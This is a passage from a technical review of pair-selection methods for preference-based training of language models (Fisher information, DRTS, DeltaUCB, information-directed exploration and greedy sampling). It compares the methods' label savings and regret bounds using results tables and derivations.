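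The score contains no slope, so the rule can favour saturated pairs. The supporting theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, which excludes the pairs where the missing slope matters most. The theorem also covers only very wide, fully connected networks. The language models that Lin and colleagues test are transformers, and they acknowledge that one step of the proof is missing for that architecture.

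In practice, the method also scales every gradient to norm 1 so that a response's length does not distort its score. The paper contradicts itself on whether the unscaled rule favours short or long responses, but scaling improved results on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on WebGPT and on TL;DR summaries. In each round, they generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and had 50 of the pairs labelled by a reward model trained on human comparisons. The same reward model scored the final responses. ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than the other rules overall, but in one setting its lead had nearly disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues note that the rules tend to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy datasets.

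The large-gap rule of Muldrew and colleagues did well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama-2, where it helped in the first round and hurt later. Lin and colleagues attribute the change partly to the model's confident predictions becoming more accurate. The comparison with APO is less fair, because APO kept the initial responses while the other methods generated new ones every round. Lin and colleagues do not state how many times they repeated each run.

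Another experiment shows why it may help to measure uncertainty in the model itself. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different example answers and then trained each on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that gave the best win rate for one copy gave the worst for the other.

### DRTS and DeltaUCB

Melikidze and colleagues start from a much more varied pool. For each prompt, 30 language models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters write one response each. Twenty small networks, built on a frozen reward model that others had already trained, predict the reward of every response. For response $j$, the average prediction $\hat r_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ give an upper and a lower limit,

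$$u_j = \hat r_j + c\,s_j, \qquad l_j = \hat r_j - c\,s_j,$$

with $c$ equal to 1 or 2. The procedure selects one pair for each prompt, collects the labels and updates the small networks after every 64 prompts.

Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random value between the limits for each response and takes the response with the highest value. It then draws new values and takes the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB involves no randomness and selects

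$$\arg\max_{j\neq j'}\; \sigma(u_j - l_{j'}).$$

Because $\sigma$ is an increasing function, DeltaUCB normally pairs the response whose reward has the highest upper limit with the one whose reward has the lowest lower limit. For the first of these, it would choose a response with an estimated reward of 3 and a margin of 2 (upper limit 5) over one with an estimate of 4 and a margin of 0.5 (upper limit 4.5). Neither rule penalizes a pair for saturation.

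Melikidze and colleagues tested the rules on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. In the table, the DPO column shows the average gain on four benchmarks (GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2), and the last column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. All scores run from 0 to 1.

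| Rule | Responses scored per prompt | Average score gap | Gain from DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four random responses against another of the four | 4 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best of 30 against worst of 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen: 32-billion model against 0.6-billion model | 0 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
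| InfoMax: most uncertain win probability | 2 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two likely best responses | 2 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB matched or beat the full random dataset with between a twelfth and a sixth of the labels when the model was trained with DPO. The saving was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the full random dataset. Much of the average DPO gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, but without it DRTS still gained 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random selection.

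Repeated runs support the DPO result but not the reward-model result. With DPO, the average gain over five seeds was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Both averages are lower than the figures in the table but more than twice the gain from random pairs. For the reward model, the averages were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, with standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.011. Random selection scored 0.278 in its one reported run.

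Tuning may explain part of the difference between the table and the repeated runs. Melikidze and colleagues tried twelve settings for each uncertainty-based rule and chose the best by benchmark performance, separately for DPO and for reward modelling. Random selection has no such settings. They also tested other prompts. Across four prompt collections, one of which combines two of the others, the average DPO gain was 0.106 for DRTS, 0.109 for DeltaUCB and 0.043 for random pairs. The average reward-model gains were much closer together: 0.306, 0.319 and 0.283, in the same order.

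Generating the responses took about 600 GPU hours, compared with 32 for the selection loop. Scoring all 30 responses per prompt took another 600, although a developer using DRTS or DeltaUCB would need to score only two. At $1.30 per human label, avoiding 50,000 labels would save $65,000. The saving might be smaller in a specialised field, because the predictions relied on a reward model that was already good at general chat.

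### Learning a reward or improving a policy

In the UltraFeedback results, every rule with an average score gap above 1.6 gained at least 0.11 with DPO, and every rule with a gap below 1 gained less than 0.05. The reward-model results do not follow this pattern. InfoMax, with a gap of 0.51, did slightly better than random selection, while DeltaQwen, with a gap of 1.63, did far worse than every other rule.

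DeltaQwen shows most clearly that learning a reward and improving a policy are different aims. It always labels the larger model's response as the winner, without an annotator, so its labels contain no new information about anyone's preferences. Yet it gave the best DPO result. The gain must therefore have come from the texts themselves, which give the policy examples to imitate and to avoid. The same dataset produced a poor reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in responses from a single model family.

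The first step of DPO training explains why large gaps help a policy. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the update for a policy that multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{v^\top\phi(x,y)}$ and rescales them, where $\phi$ is a feature vector and training adjusts $v$. Every pair starts with the same weight of ½, because the policy and the reference model are identical, and the update points from the loser's features towards the winner's. If the better response wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, the average first step is

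$$\eta\beta\left(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\right) z,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $z$ now points from the worse response to the better one. For a near-tie, opposite labels cancel out on average. If the features vary independently with variance 1 among the reference model's responses, this step raises the expected reward in proportion to $\Delta\,(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12)$, which never saturates.

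In the earlier example, assuming the estimated gaps are correct, this expression equals 5.0 for pair A, 1.06 for B, 0.48 for C and zero for D. Pair A therefore improves the policy about ten times as much as C in the first step, although C provides about 1,800 times as much information about the weights. A's advantage shrinks as training continues, because the policy learns to separate A's responses and the weight on that pair falls. Any remaining errors in the weights then matter more, and correcting them requires informative labels.

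*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) similarly uses a convergence bound to show that DPO converges faster on pairs with large reward gaps, provided that the policy's probabilities also differ widely in the same direction.

By this argument, a pair should have a clear gap, but not necessarily the largest possible one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selected responses by how many standard deviations their reward was from the mean for the prompt. Pairing a response two deviations above the mean with one two deviations below gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than the usual practice of pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing a response two deviations above the mean with one only one deviation above gave 34.63%.

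Requiring a large gap in ratings can also leave too little data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that near-ties can destabilise DPO but remain useful for supervised fine-tuning. Its method trains on easy pairs with a preference loss and on difficult pairs with a supervised loss.

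The advantage of large gaps also depends on the training loss. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. With SimPO, the average gain was 0.166 for random pairs, 0.175 for DeltaUCB and 0.181 for both DRTS and the best-of-four heuristic. Repeated SimPO runs on a fixed dataset had a standard deviation of 0.015, so these differences are too small to show which rule is best. Starting from DPO with random pairs, switching to SimPO helped more than switching to DRTS. DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best results with fewer labels. With IPO, DRTS gained 0.158 and random pairs 0.123, while InfoMax reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to almost zero.

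The two recommendations therefore conflict less than they seem to. Developers have good reason to prefer clear gaps when they train a policy directly on the selected pairs, at least with DPO, but those who want an accurate reward model to rank responses or guide later training have better reason to use Fisher information. The evidence for using Fisher information is incomplete, because the UltraFeedback comparison did not include a D-optimal rule. Its judge also always preferred the response with the higher score, so the experiment lacked the random label noise that the Fisher argument depends on.

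### Choosing the annotator as well

A learner can also choose whom to ask. In the model with reliability coefficients that Liu and colleagues describe, annotator $j$ prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\rho_j\Delta)$, where a larger $\rho_j$ means more consistent choices. Differentiating the log-likelihood gives the information from one label as

$$\rho_j^2\,\sigma'(\rho_j\Delta)\,zz^\top.$$

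*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the pair and the annotator together to maximise the determinant of the estimated information matrix. It criticises designs that use only $\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ because they omit the slopes and so have no guarantee of optimality.

The best annotator for a pair is not always the most reliable one. The table gives the factor that multiplies $zz^\top$.

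| Annotator | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent ($\rho = 0.5$) | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| Typical ($\rho = 1$) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0066 |
| Very consistent ($\rho = 3$) | 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.0000028 |

On a near-tie, the very consistent annotator provides 36 times as much information as the inconsistent one. At a gap of 5, the inconsistent annotator provides over 6,000 times as much, because the very consistent one almost always makes the same choice. Under this model, this suggests sending close calls to experts and clear cases to less consistent annotators.

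This advice fails for careless errors, which do not become rarer as the gap grows. The learner also needs additional labels to estimate each person's reliability.

### When random selection does as well

In other experiments, the benefit of active selection depended on how reward uncertainty was estimated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection for several estimation methods, using significance tests on the learning curves. Active selection clearly helped deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best estimate. It did not help dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network. With the paper's own method, active selection only matched random selection.

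For online DPO, *Random Is Hard to Beat* found little or no benefit from active selection. It tested one active strategy, which chose high-entropy prompts and then filtered pairs by reward gap. Neither this strategy nor random selection consistently did better when judged by DeBERTa, Skywork, Beaver and GPT-5. The paper argues that current models already learn a lot from pretraining and that their own responses form a rich enough pool without careful selection.

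This may differ from the large DPO gains on UltraFeedback because the response pools differ. Responses from 30 models range from excellent to useless, and the best and worst differed by an average of 3.3 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 1 point for a random pair. Responses from a single policy usually differ much less, so there is less to gain from a selection rule. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only small models, so its results don't show whether active selection would help at 70 billion parameters or more.

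## Google DeepMind's experiments on uncertainty-guided RLHF

Researchers at Google DeepMind have reported much larger savings from selecting pairs among a single model's responses. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four selection rules while keeping the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed. Only a reward model learned from the labels. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and the rule picked two of them for a simulated annotator:

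- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose win probability is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions at random and takes the top response under each.

Infomax and double Thompson sampling need a set of plausible reward functions, which an epistemic neural network supplies. The network takes the prompt, the response, and an extra input called the epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a different reward function. In this experiment, the index selected one of ten small networks that shared Gemini Nano's frozen final layer.

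Unlike a single network, an ensemble can distinguish a known tie from a pair whose winner is uncertain. If half its members give the first response a 95% chance of winning and half give it 5%, the ensemble's predicted probability that two labels on that pair agree is 90.5%, compared with 50% for a known tie. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the ensemble and a single network predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels together.

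The researchers tested each rule by using its reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses to each test prompt. Double Thompson sampling had the best average result over five random seeds. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind.

The test helps explain this order because the reward model has to pick the best of 100 responses, which requires accuracy about the top few. Two randomly chosen responses are both in the top ten less than 1% of the time. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on likely winners, whereas infomax may use labels to refine its reward estimate for a response already known to be poor.

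Saturation hardly affected these results. The simulated annotator drew its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and two labels on the same pair agreed 62% of the time on average. If one response wins with probability $p$, two labels agree with probability $1-2p(1-p)$, where $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the logistic curve. The average slope was therefore 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25, so most comparisons were informative. The tenfold saving came from directing labels towards good responses.

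### Training the policy as labels arrive

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, also trained the language model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on example answers. They used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science, with another 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human choices, stood in for human annotators. It scored both responses and drew the label at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability calculated from the scores.

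Their online loop handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, sampling every token from the five likeliest.
2. The procedure selects two of the 16, and the simulated annotator chooses between them.
3. The reward model takes one gradient step on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy is updated with the new reward model, first on these prompts and then on a further batch for which nobody provides labels.

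Both models therefore change a little after every batch, instead of being retrained from scratch. The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that raises or lowers the probability of a sampled response in proportion to a signal. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the main part of the update is

$$\Big(\hat p(y\succ y'\mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

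where $\hat p$ is the reward model's estimate of the win probability and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. The signal depends on a win probability, so even an enormous estimated reward gap can't push it much above ½. A second term pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent parameters. This limits how fast the policy changes, but it does not tie the policy to the starting model as the usual KL penalty does.

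Without the nudge, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but less than the nudge did.

The arithmetic suggests why such a small constant matters. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives $y$ a 90% chance of winning, the signals are $+0.4$ for $y$ and $-0.4$ for $y'$. Adding the two updates gives

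$$\big(\hat p-\tfrac12\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big] + \epsilon\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)+\nabla\log\pi(y')\big].$$

The first part depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, as the DPO loss does. Lowering both probabilities can satisfy it, as long as the loser's falls faster, and the freed probability may go to text that the policy never sampled. The second part raises both probabilities. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the signals become $+0.45$ and $-0.35$.

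In ordinary REINFORCE, adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average, because the responses are sampled from the policy's full distribution. Here, each token is sampled from only the five most likely at that step. For a randomly drawn response, the nudge therefore raises the total probability of those five tokens on average, which counteracts a drift towards unlikely text.

The nudge also has the opposite effect to the bonus in XPO, which lowers the probability of responses the model has already produced. Asghari and colleagues keep the policy close to its own samples and explore only through their choice of pairs.

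### Selecting two of sixteen responses

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. The method, which the paper calls information-directed exploration, sends the annotator the pair that solves

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_{z}\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y)-r_z(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

where $r_z$ is one of 100 plausible reward functions and the variance runs over all 100. This is the infomax rule of 2024 with a larger ensemble.

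Each of the 100 reward functions adds the outputs of its own pair of small networks. One, the prior network, keeps its random initial weights. The other trains on the labels and learns to correct for the prior network's random output, but only where the labels show what the reward should be, so the reward functions continue to disagree elsewhere. A separate output network provides the single best estimate of the reward, which is used to train the policy. All these networks share the Gemma layers, but only the output network's errors change those layers.

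The variance rule avoids both kinds of uninformative pair. For the pairs in the earlier table on information gain, the variance is zero when the responses are nearly identical, about $2\times10^{-7}$ when only the margin is in dispute, and 0.20 when the winner is in dispute.

Information gain differs between the last two cases by a factor of only about 2,000, so the variance rule penalizes saturated pairs more. For small uncertainties, the variance of the win probability is roughly $\sigma'(\Delta)^2$ times the variance of the estimated gap, while information gain is roughly $\tfrac12\sigma'(\Delta)$ times that variance. A pair with a gap of 5 therefore needs a standard deviation 38 times that of a near-tie to score as highly under the variance rule, and 6 times under information gain.

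Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. Of 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The ensemble had not yet been trained on any labels, but its random networks gave different predictions for the second pair because Gemma's pretrained layers already represented the two answers differently.

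The rule fell behind in 2024 but succeeded in 2026. One likely reason is that the candidates now come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer of them are clearly poor and fewer labels are wasted. The 2026 comparison does not include double Thompson sampling, so it is unclear which of the two rules would do better in the new set-up.

The policy also learns from different pairs than the reward model does. The UltraFeedback results showed that the pairs infomax selects can be poor training data for a policy. In the online loop, the policy trains on the labelled pair and also on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the 16. For the labelled pair, it uses the reward model's estimated win probability instead of the raw label, so an unresolved near-tie gives a signal close to zero. This largely removes the conflict between selecting near-ties and selecting clear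 gaps, but it requires maintaining a separate reward model.

### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods with about the same number of parameters.

| Method | Source of the responses | Training | Pair for the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Reward model first, then policy | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Both models start afresh each time | Random |
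| Online RLHF | Current policy | Both models change after every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Same as online RLHF | Highest variance among 16 |

The researchers measured performance as the probability that the simulated annotator would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's, averaged over the 1,000 evaluation prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs $1.30, so the difference of about 180,000 labels would cost about $234,000.

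This tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and pair selection. Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration best isolates the effect of selection, because the two share the same training loop. Information-directed exploration also has a larger output network, but a larger one did not help the other methods. Information-directed exploration had higher win rates than online RLHF, and the paper concludes that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains. The paper plots all four methods as curves but gives a ratio only for the full method against offline RLHF. It does not report how many labels online RLHF with random pairs needs to match offline RLHF with 200,000. If that number were 50,000, for example, online training would account for a factor of 4 and selection for a factor of 2.5.

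The gain from online training also combines the effects of several changes. Unlike offline RLHF, the online method uses the nudge, trains its policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, and adds policy updates on unlabelled prompts. Some of these changes might have helped the offline method too. The researchers did give offline RLHF one protection against collapse by saving its policy every 160 batches and keeping the version with the highest win rate on the tuning prompts.

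Periodic RLHF is closer than offline RLHF to how iterative training works in practice, so the saving in labels over a pipeline with frequent updates would probably be smaller than tenfold. A comparison with periodic RLHF at 20,000 labels can't measure that saving, because periodic RLHF works exactly like offline RLHF until 25,600 labels, when it first replaces the policy that generates responses.

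A separate test supports keeping a reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried several ways of updating the policy directly from labels, as online DPO does. The best of these did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method. The lack of a separate reward model may be one reason the exploration bonuses added to iterative DPO produced only small gains, though those experiments also used far fewer rounds of updating.

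The paper understates the savings in earlier work, putting them at two- to fivefold when Dwaracherla and colleagues had already reported a tenfold saving and Das and colleagues an eightfold one. However, each figure has a different baseline. The 2024 comparison by Dwaracherla and colleagues held the language model fixed and changed only the selection rule, so its tenfold figure measures selection alone. The 2026 figure includes training a policy, so it is more relevant to a developer who wants a better one.

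### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper also projects that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF. Nobody has run either experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of each method,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the losing rate $1-w$ falls. Doubling the labels multiplies the losing rate by $2^{-b}$.

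To find the gain, they asked how many offline labels would give the same fitted win rate. Setting the two curves equal gives

$$n_{\mathrm{off}} = a_{\mathrm{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{b/b_{\mathrm{off}}}.$$

If $b$ is larger than $b_{\mathrm{off}}$, the gain grows with every additional label. If the reported gains are exactly 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, then using 50 times as many labels with the new method is equivalent to using 5,000 times as many offline, so $b/b_{\mathrm{off}}$ is about 2.2.

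The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the gain at 20,000 labels is still 10-fold, a ratio of 2 gives a 500-fold gain at a million labels, a ratio of 1.5 gives 70-fold, and a ratio of 1 (equal exponents) leaves it at 10-fold. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment collected.

The formula assumes that both win rates approach 100% as labels accumulate, which can't be true for every prompt. If the best possible response has a reward only 2 higher than the starting model's, it wins 88% of the time, and training can't raise that. In the 2024 experiments, all the performance curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. They still expected the advantage of efficient exploration to grow with the number of labels, possibly to several orders of magnitude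 with billions of labels.

If the new method levels off before a million labels, the projected match with a billion offline labels is no longer supported. If offline RLHF levels off first, no number of offline labels will match the new method, and the ratio becomes infinite. A very large gain can therefore mean that the baseline has stopped improving. The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold figure is a projection, better read as a sign that the gap between the two curves was widening over the range tested.

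### The simulated annotator and later work

The simulated annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the same model that the learner fits. It makes no careless errors, and one reward function determines all its choices. Careless errors may do limited harm to the selection rule, since they are most misleading on pairs with a clear winner, which the rule avoids. Differences between people are a more serious problem. When annotators systematically disagree about a pair, the ensemble can't learn a single correct answer, and more labels on such pairs may do little to improve the policy.

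The simulated annotator also judged the final policies, as in part of the SE-POPO evaluation, so high win rates may partly reflect its quirks. Asghari and colleagues chose a much larger model as the annotator so that its preferences would be complex relative to what the 9-billion-parameter models could represent, as human preferences may be. This makes the task more realistic but does not replace a test with human annotators. The experiment also did not vary the reward range, so it does not show how the method performs as saturation increases.

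Other researchers would find the result hard to check because the prompts come from an internal Google collection and the paper's stated intention is "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". There appears to be no published replication.

A later paper, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), offers some indirect support. It cites the DeepMind paper but does not run its algorithm. Its method, which has public code, also uses an ensemble of reward models, mainly to decide which prompts need an annotator's label. The policy generates 20 responses to a prompt, and each reward model selects its highest-scoring response. If the selections are split, an annotator, here another reward model, compares two of the responses. If the selections largely agree, the ensemble's average prediction serves as the label.

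On Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three seeds each, AERO reached higher win rates than online DPO and two exploration methods with the same number of requested labels, up to about 30,000. The closest competitor was SEA, an earlier method that also selects pairs with an ensemble. Both beat online DPO, which has no selection rule. Singhal and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model too, but with only one seed. AERO also trains the policy on labels it predicts itself, so its lead does not measure the value of selection alone.

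## Whether sampling from the current policy explores enough

The DeepMind method uses a selection rule but no exploration bonus. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use neither. They prove that ordinary sampling collects enough information as long as the KL penalty is kept. Their proof starts from the closed-form policy.

### A floor under every response

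Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write $\eta = 1/\beta$. For any estimated reward $\hat r$, right or wrong, the closed-form policy multiplies a response's reference probability by $e^{\eta\hat r(x,y)}$ and divides it by $Z(x)$. The first factor lies between 1 and $e^\eta$. $Z(x)$ is the average of that factor over the reference model's responses, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

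$$e^{-\eta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{\eta}.$$

The policy therefore keeps at least a fraction $e^{-\eta}$ of each response's original probability, however bad the estimate is. If the reference model produces a response 1% of the time and $\eta = 1$, its probability never falls below 0.37%. With $\eta = 10$, the minimum is about one in 2.2 million. Any single long text has a tiny probability, so it matters that the same limits also apply to any set of responses, such as all correct proofs of a theorem.

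Without the penalty, the probability of sampling a response can fall to zero. The best policy for an estimated reward then always produces the response that scores highest, so one early mistake in the estimate can keep a good response out of the data forever.

### Greedy sampling

A greedy learner acts on its best current estimate and makes no allowance for uncertainty. In each round of Wu and colleagues' algorithm:

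1. The current policy generates one response to a new prompt, and the reference model generates the other.
2. An annotator marks the better one.
3. The learner fits a reward function to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood and switches to the closed-form policy for that reward.

This is essentially XPO with the weight of its bonus set to zero.

The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that contains the true one. The learner must also find the best-fitting reward function and the closed-form policy exactly, which nobody can do for a language model. Regret here measures how far the learner's policy falls short of the best policy in reward minus the KL penalty.

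That choice of objective is why the regret can grow so slowly. A policy $\pi$ falls short of the best regularized policy $\pi^\star_\beta$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)$, and when the error in the estimated reward is small, the KL divergence grows with its square. Wu and colleagues bound each round's loss by $\eta$ times the mean squared error of the estimated reward. If the estimate is off by 0.1, the loss is at most 0.01 when $\eta = 1$. A learner that always picks the top-scoring response can lose an amount proportional to the error itself.

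As the number of labels $t$ grows, errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$ and squared errors like $1/t$. Over $T$ rounds, the errors add up to the usual $\sqrt{T}$, while the squared errors add up to only $\log T$. The number of labels needed to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ then grows like $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms, instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. But at $\eta = 10$ an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 0.1, so with a weak penalty the advantage appears only once the estimate is quite accurate.

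The full bound for Bradley–Terry feedback is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\le\; 4\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\, d\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|T}{\delta},$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class. The theorem in the main text has the factor as $e^\eta$, but the proof in the appendix arrives at $\eta e^{2\eta}$. The exponent doubles because the proof compares policies fitted to different rewards. One may multiply a response's reference probability by $e^\eta$ while the other divides it by $e^\eta$.

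The paper's result for fixed datasets weakens the case for online sampling but not the case for greedy policies. If annotators compare only the reference model's responses, in a single round, about $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels are enough. That is about 12,000 labels when $\eta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta) = 10$. The floor also holds in reverse, so the reference model already covers any response a later policy might produce. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that sampling from the current policy explores better than sampling from the reference model.

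### Replacing the eluder dimension with a logarithm

For a rich class of reward functions, the eluder dimension can be enormous. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse the same algorithm and prove a bound without it:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = O\!\left(\eta\, e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|T}{\delta}\right).$$

Wu and colleagues needed $d$ to bound how often the newest policy could produce a response on which the estimate was still badly wrong. Wang and colleagues instead use the bounded ratio to compare the newest policy with every earlier one. The argument is simplest when the learner observes rewards directly, but the bound for comparisons has the same order.

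Let $S_t$ be the mean squared error of the round-$t$ estimate $\hat r_t$ on the responses that determine that round's loss. These come from a closed-form policy whose reward lies between the estimate and the truth. Such a policy is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times as likely as any earlier policy $\pi_i$ to produce a given response, so $S_t$ is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the error of $\hat r_t$ on $\pi_i$'s responses. This holds for each of the $t-1$ earlier policies, and hence for their average:

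$$S_t \;\le\; \frac{e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[(\hat r_t - r)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{C\,e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|T}{\delta}.$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat r_t$ fits the data from those earlier policies, which limits its total error on them whatever $t$ is. The constant $C$ does not depend on the reward class. Summing $1/(t-1)$ over the rounds gives at most $1+\log T$.

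Every earlier policy would produce any given response with at least $e^{-2\eta}$ times its current probability, so no response can surprise the learner in the way that the eluder dimension measures. The same averaging would work if both responses came from the current policy, as in online DPO, but the second response would add another ratio and raise the factor to $e^{3\eta}$.

Wang and colleagues also analyse versions that explore deliberately. For Bradley–Terry feedback, their bound is of order $\eta d$ or $\sqrt{dT}$, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. This bound has no exponential factor in $\eta$, but it depends on the eluder dimension $d$. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when $e^{2\eta}\log T$ is below $d$. Over a million rounds, $d$ must exceed roughly 100 at $\eta = 1$, 5,600 at $\eta = 3$ and 6.7 billion at $\eta = 10$.

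Both groups ran small simulations. Wu and colleagues used six possible responses and compared greedy sampling with two strengths of exploration bonus at $\eta = 1$. The regret curves were similar, though greedy sampling did slightly worse in the long run. They also ran greedy sampling at $\eta = 2$ and 3, where every response keeps at least 5% of its reference probability if rewards stay between 0 and 1. These tests therefore provide little evidence about weak penalties.

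Wang and colleagues varied $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, over 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the bonus at small and moderate values of $\eta$, but higher regret at large ones, where the greedy policy could stay concentrated on a poor response. The learner observed rewards directly, so the test does not show how saturation would affect either method.

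### Where the exponential cost has gone

Neither bound contains $R_{\max}$, but only because both papers set the reward range to 1. This would be harmless if rewards were observed directly, because dividing all rewards and $\beta$ by $R_{\max}$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and $\eta$ then stands for $R_{\max}/\beta$. With comparisons, the same rescaling would change the win probabilities.

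Repeating the proof for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ puts $R_{\max}/\beta$ in the exponent. It also exposes the slope of the logistic curve. The proof converts squared errors in win probability into squared errors in reward, which costs a factor of $\kappa^2$. (Wu and colleagues use the lower bound $1/(2e)$ for the slope but forget to square it, which makes no great difference at a range of 1.) The regret is then of order

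$$\frac{\kappa^2}{\beta}\,e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|T}{\delta}.$$

| $R_{\max}$ | $\beta$ | $R_{\max}/\beta$ | $e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}$ | $\kappa^2$ | $\kappa^2 e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 26 | 190 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | 26 | $1.3\times10^{11}$ |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 7.4 | $4.9\times10^{8}$ | $3.6\times10^{8}$ |
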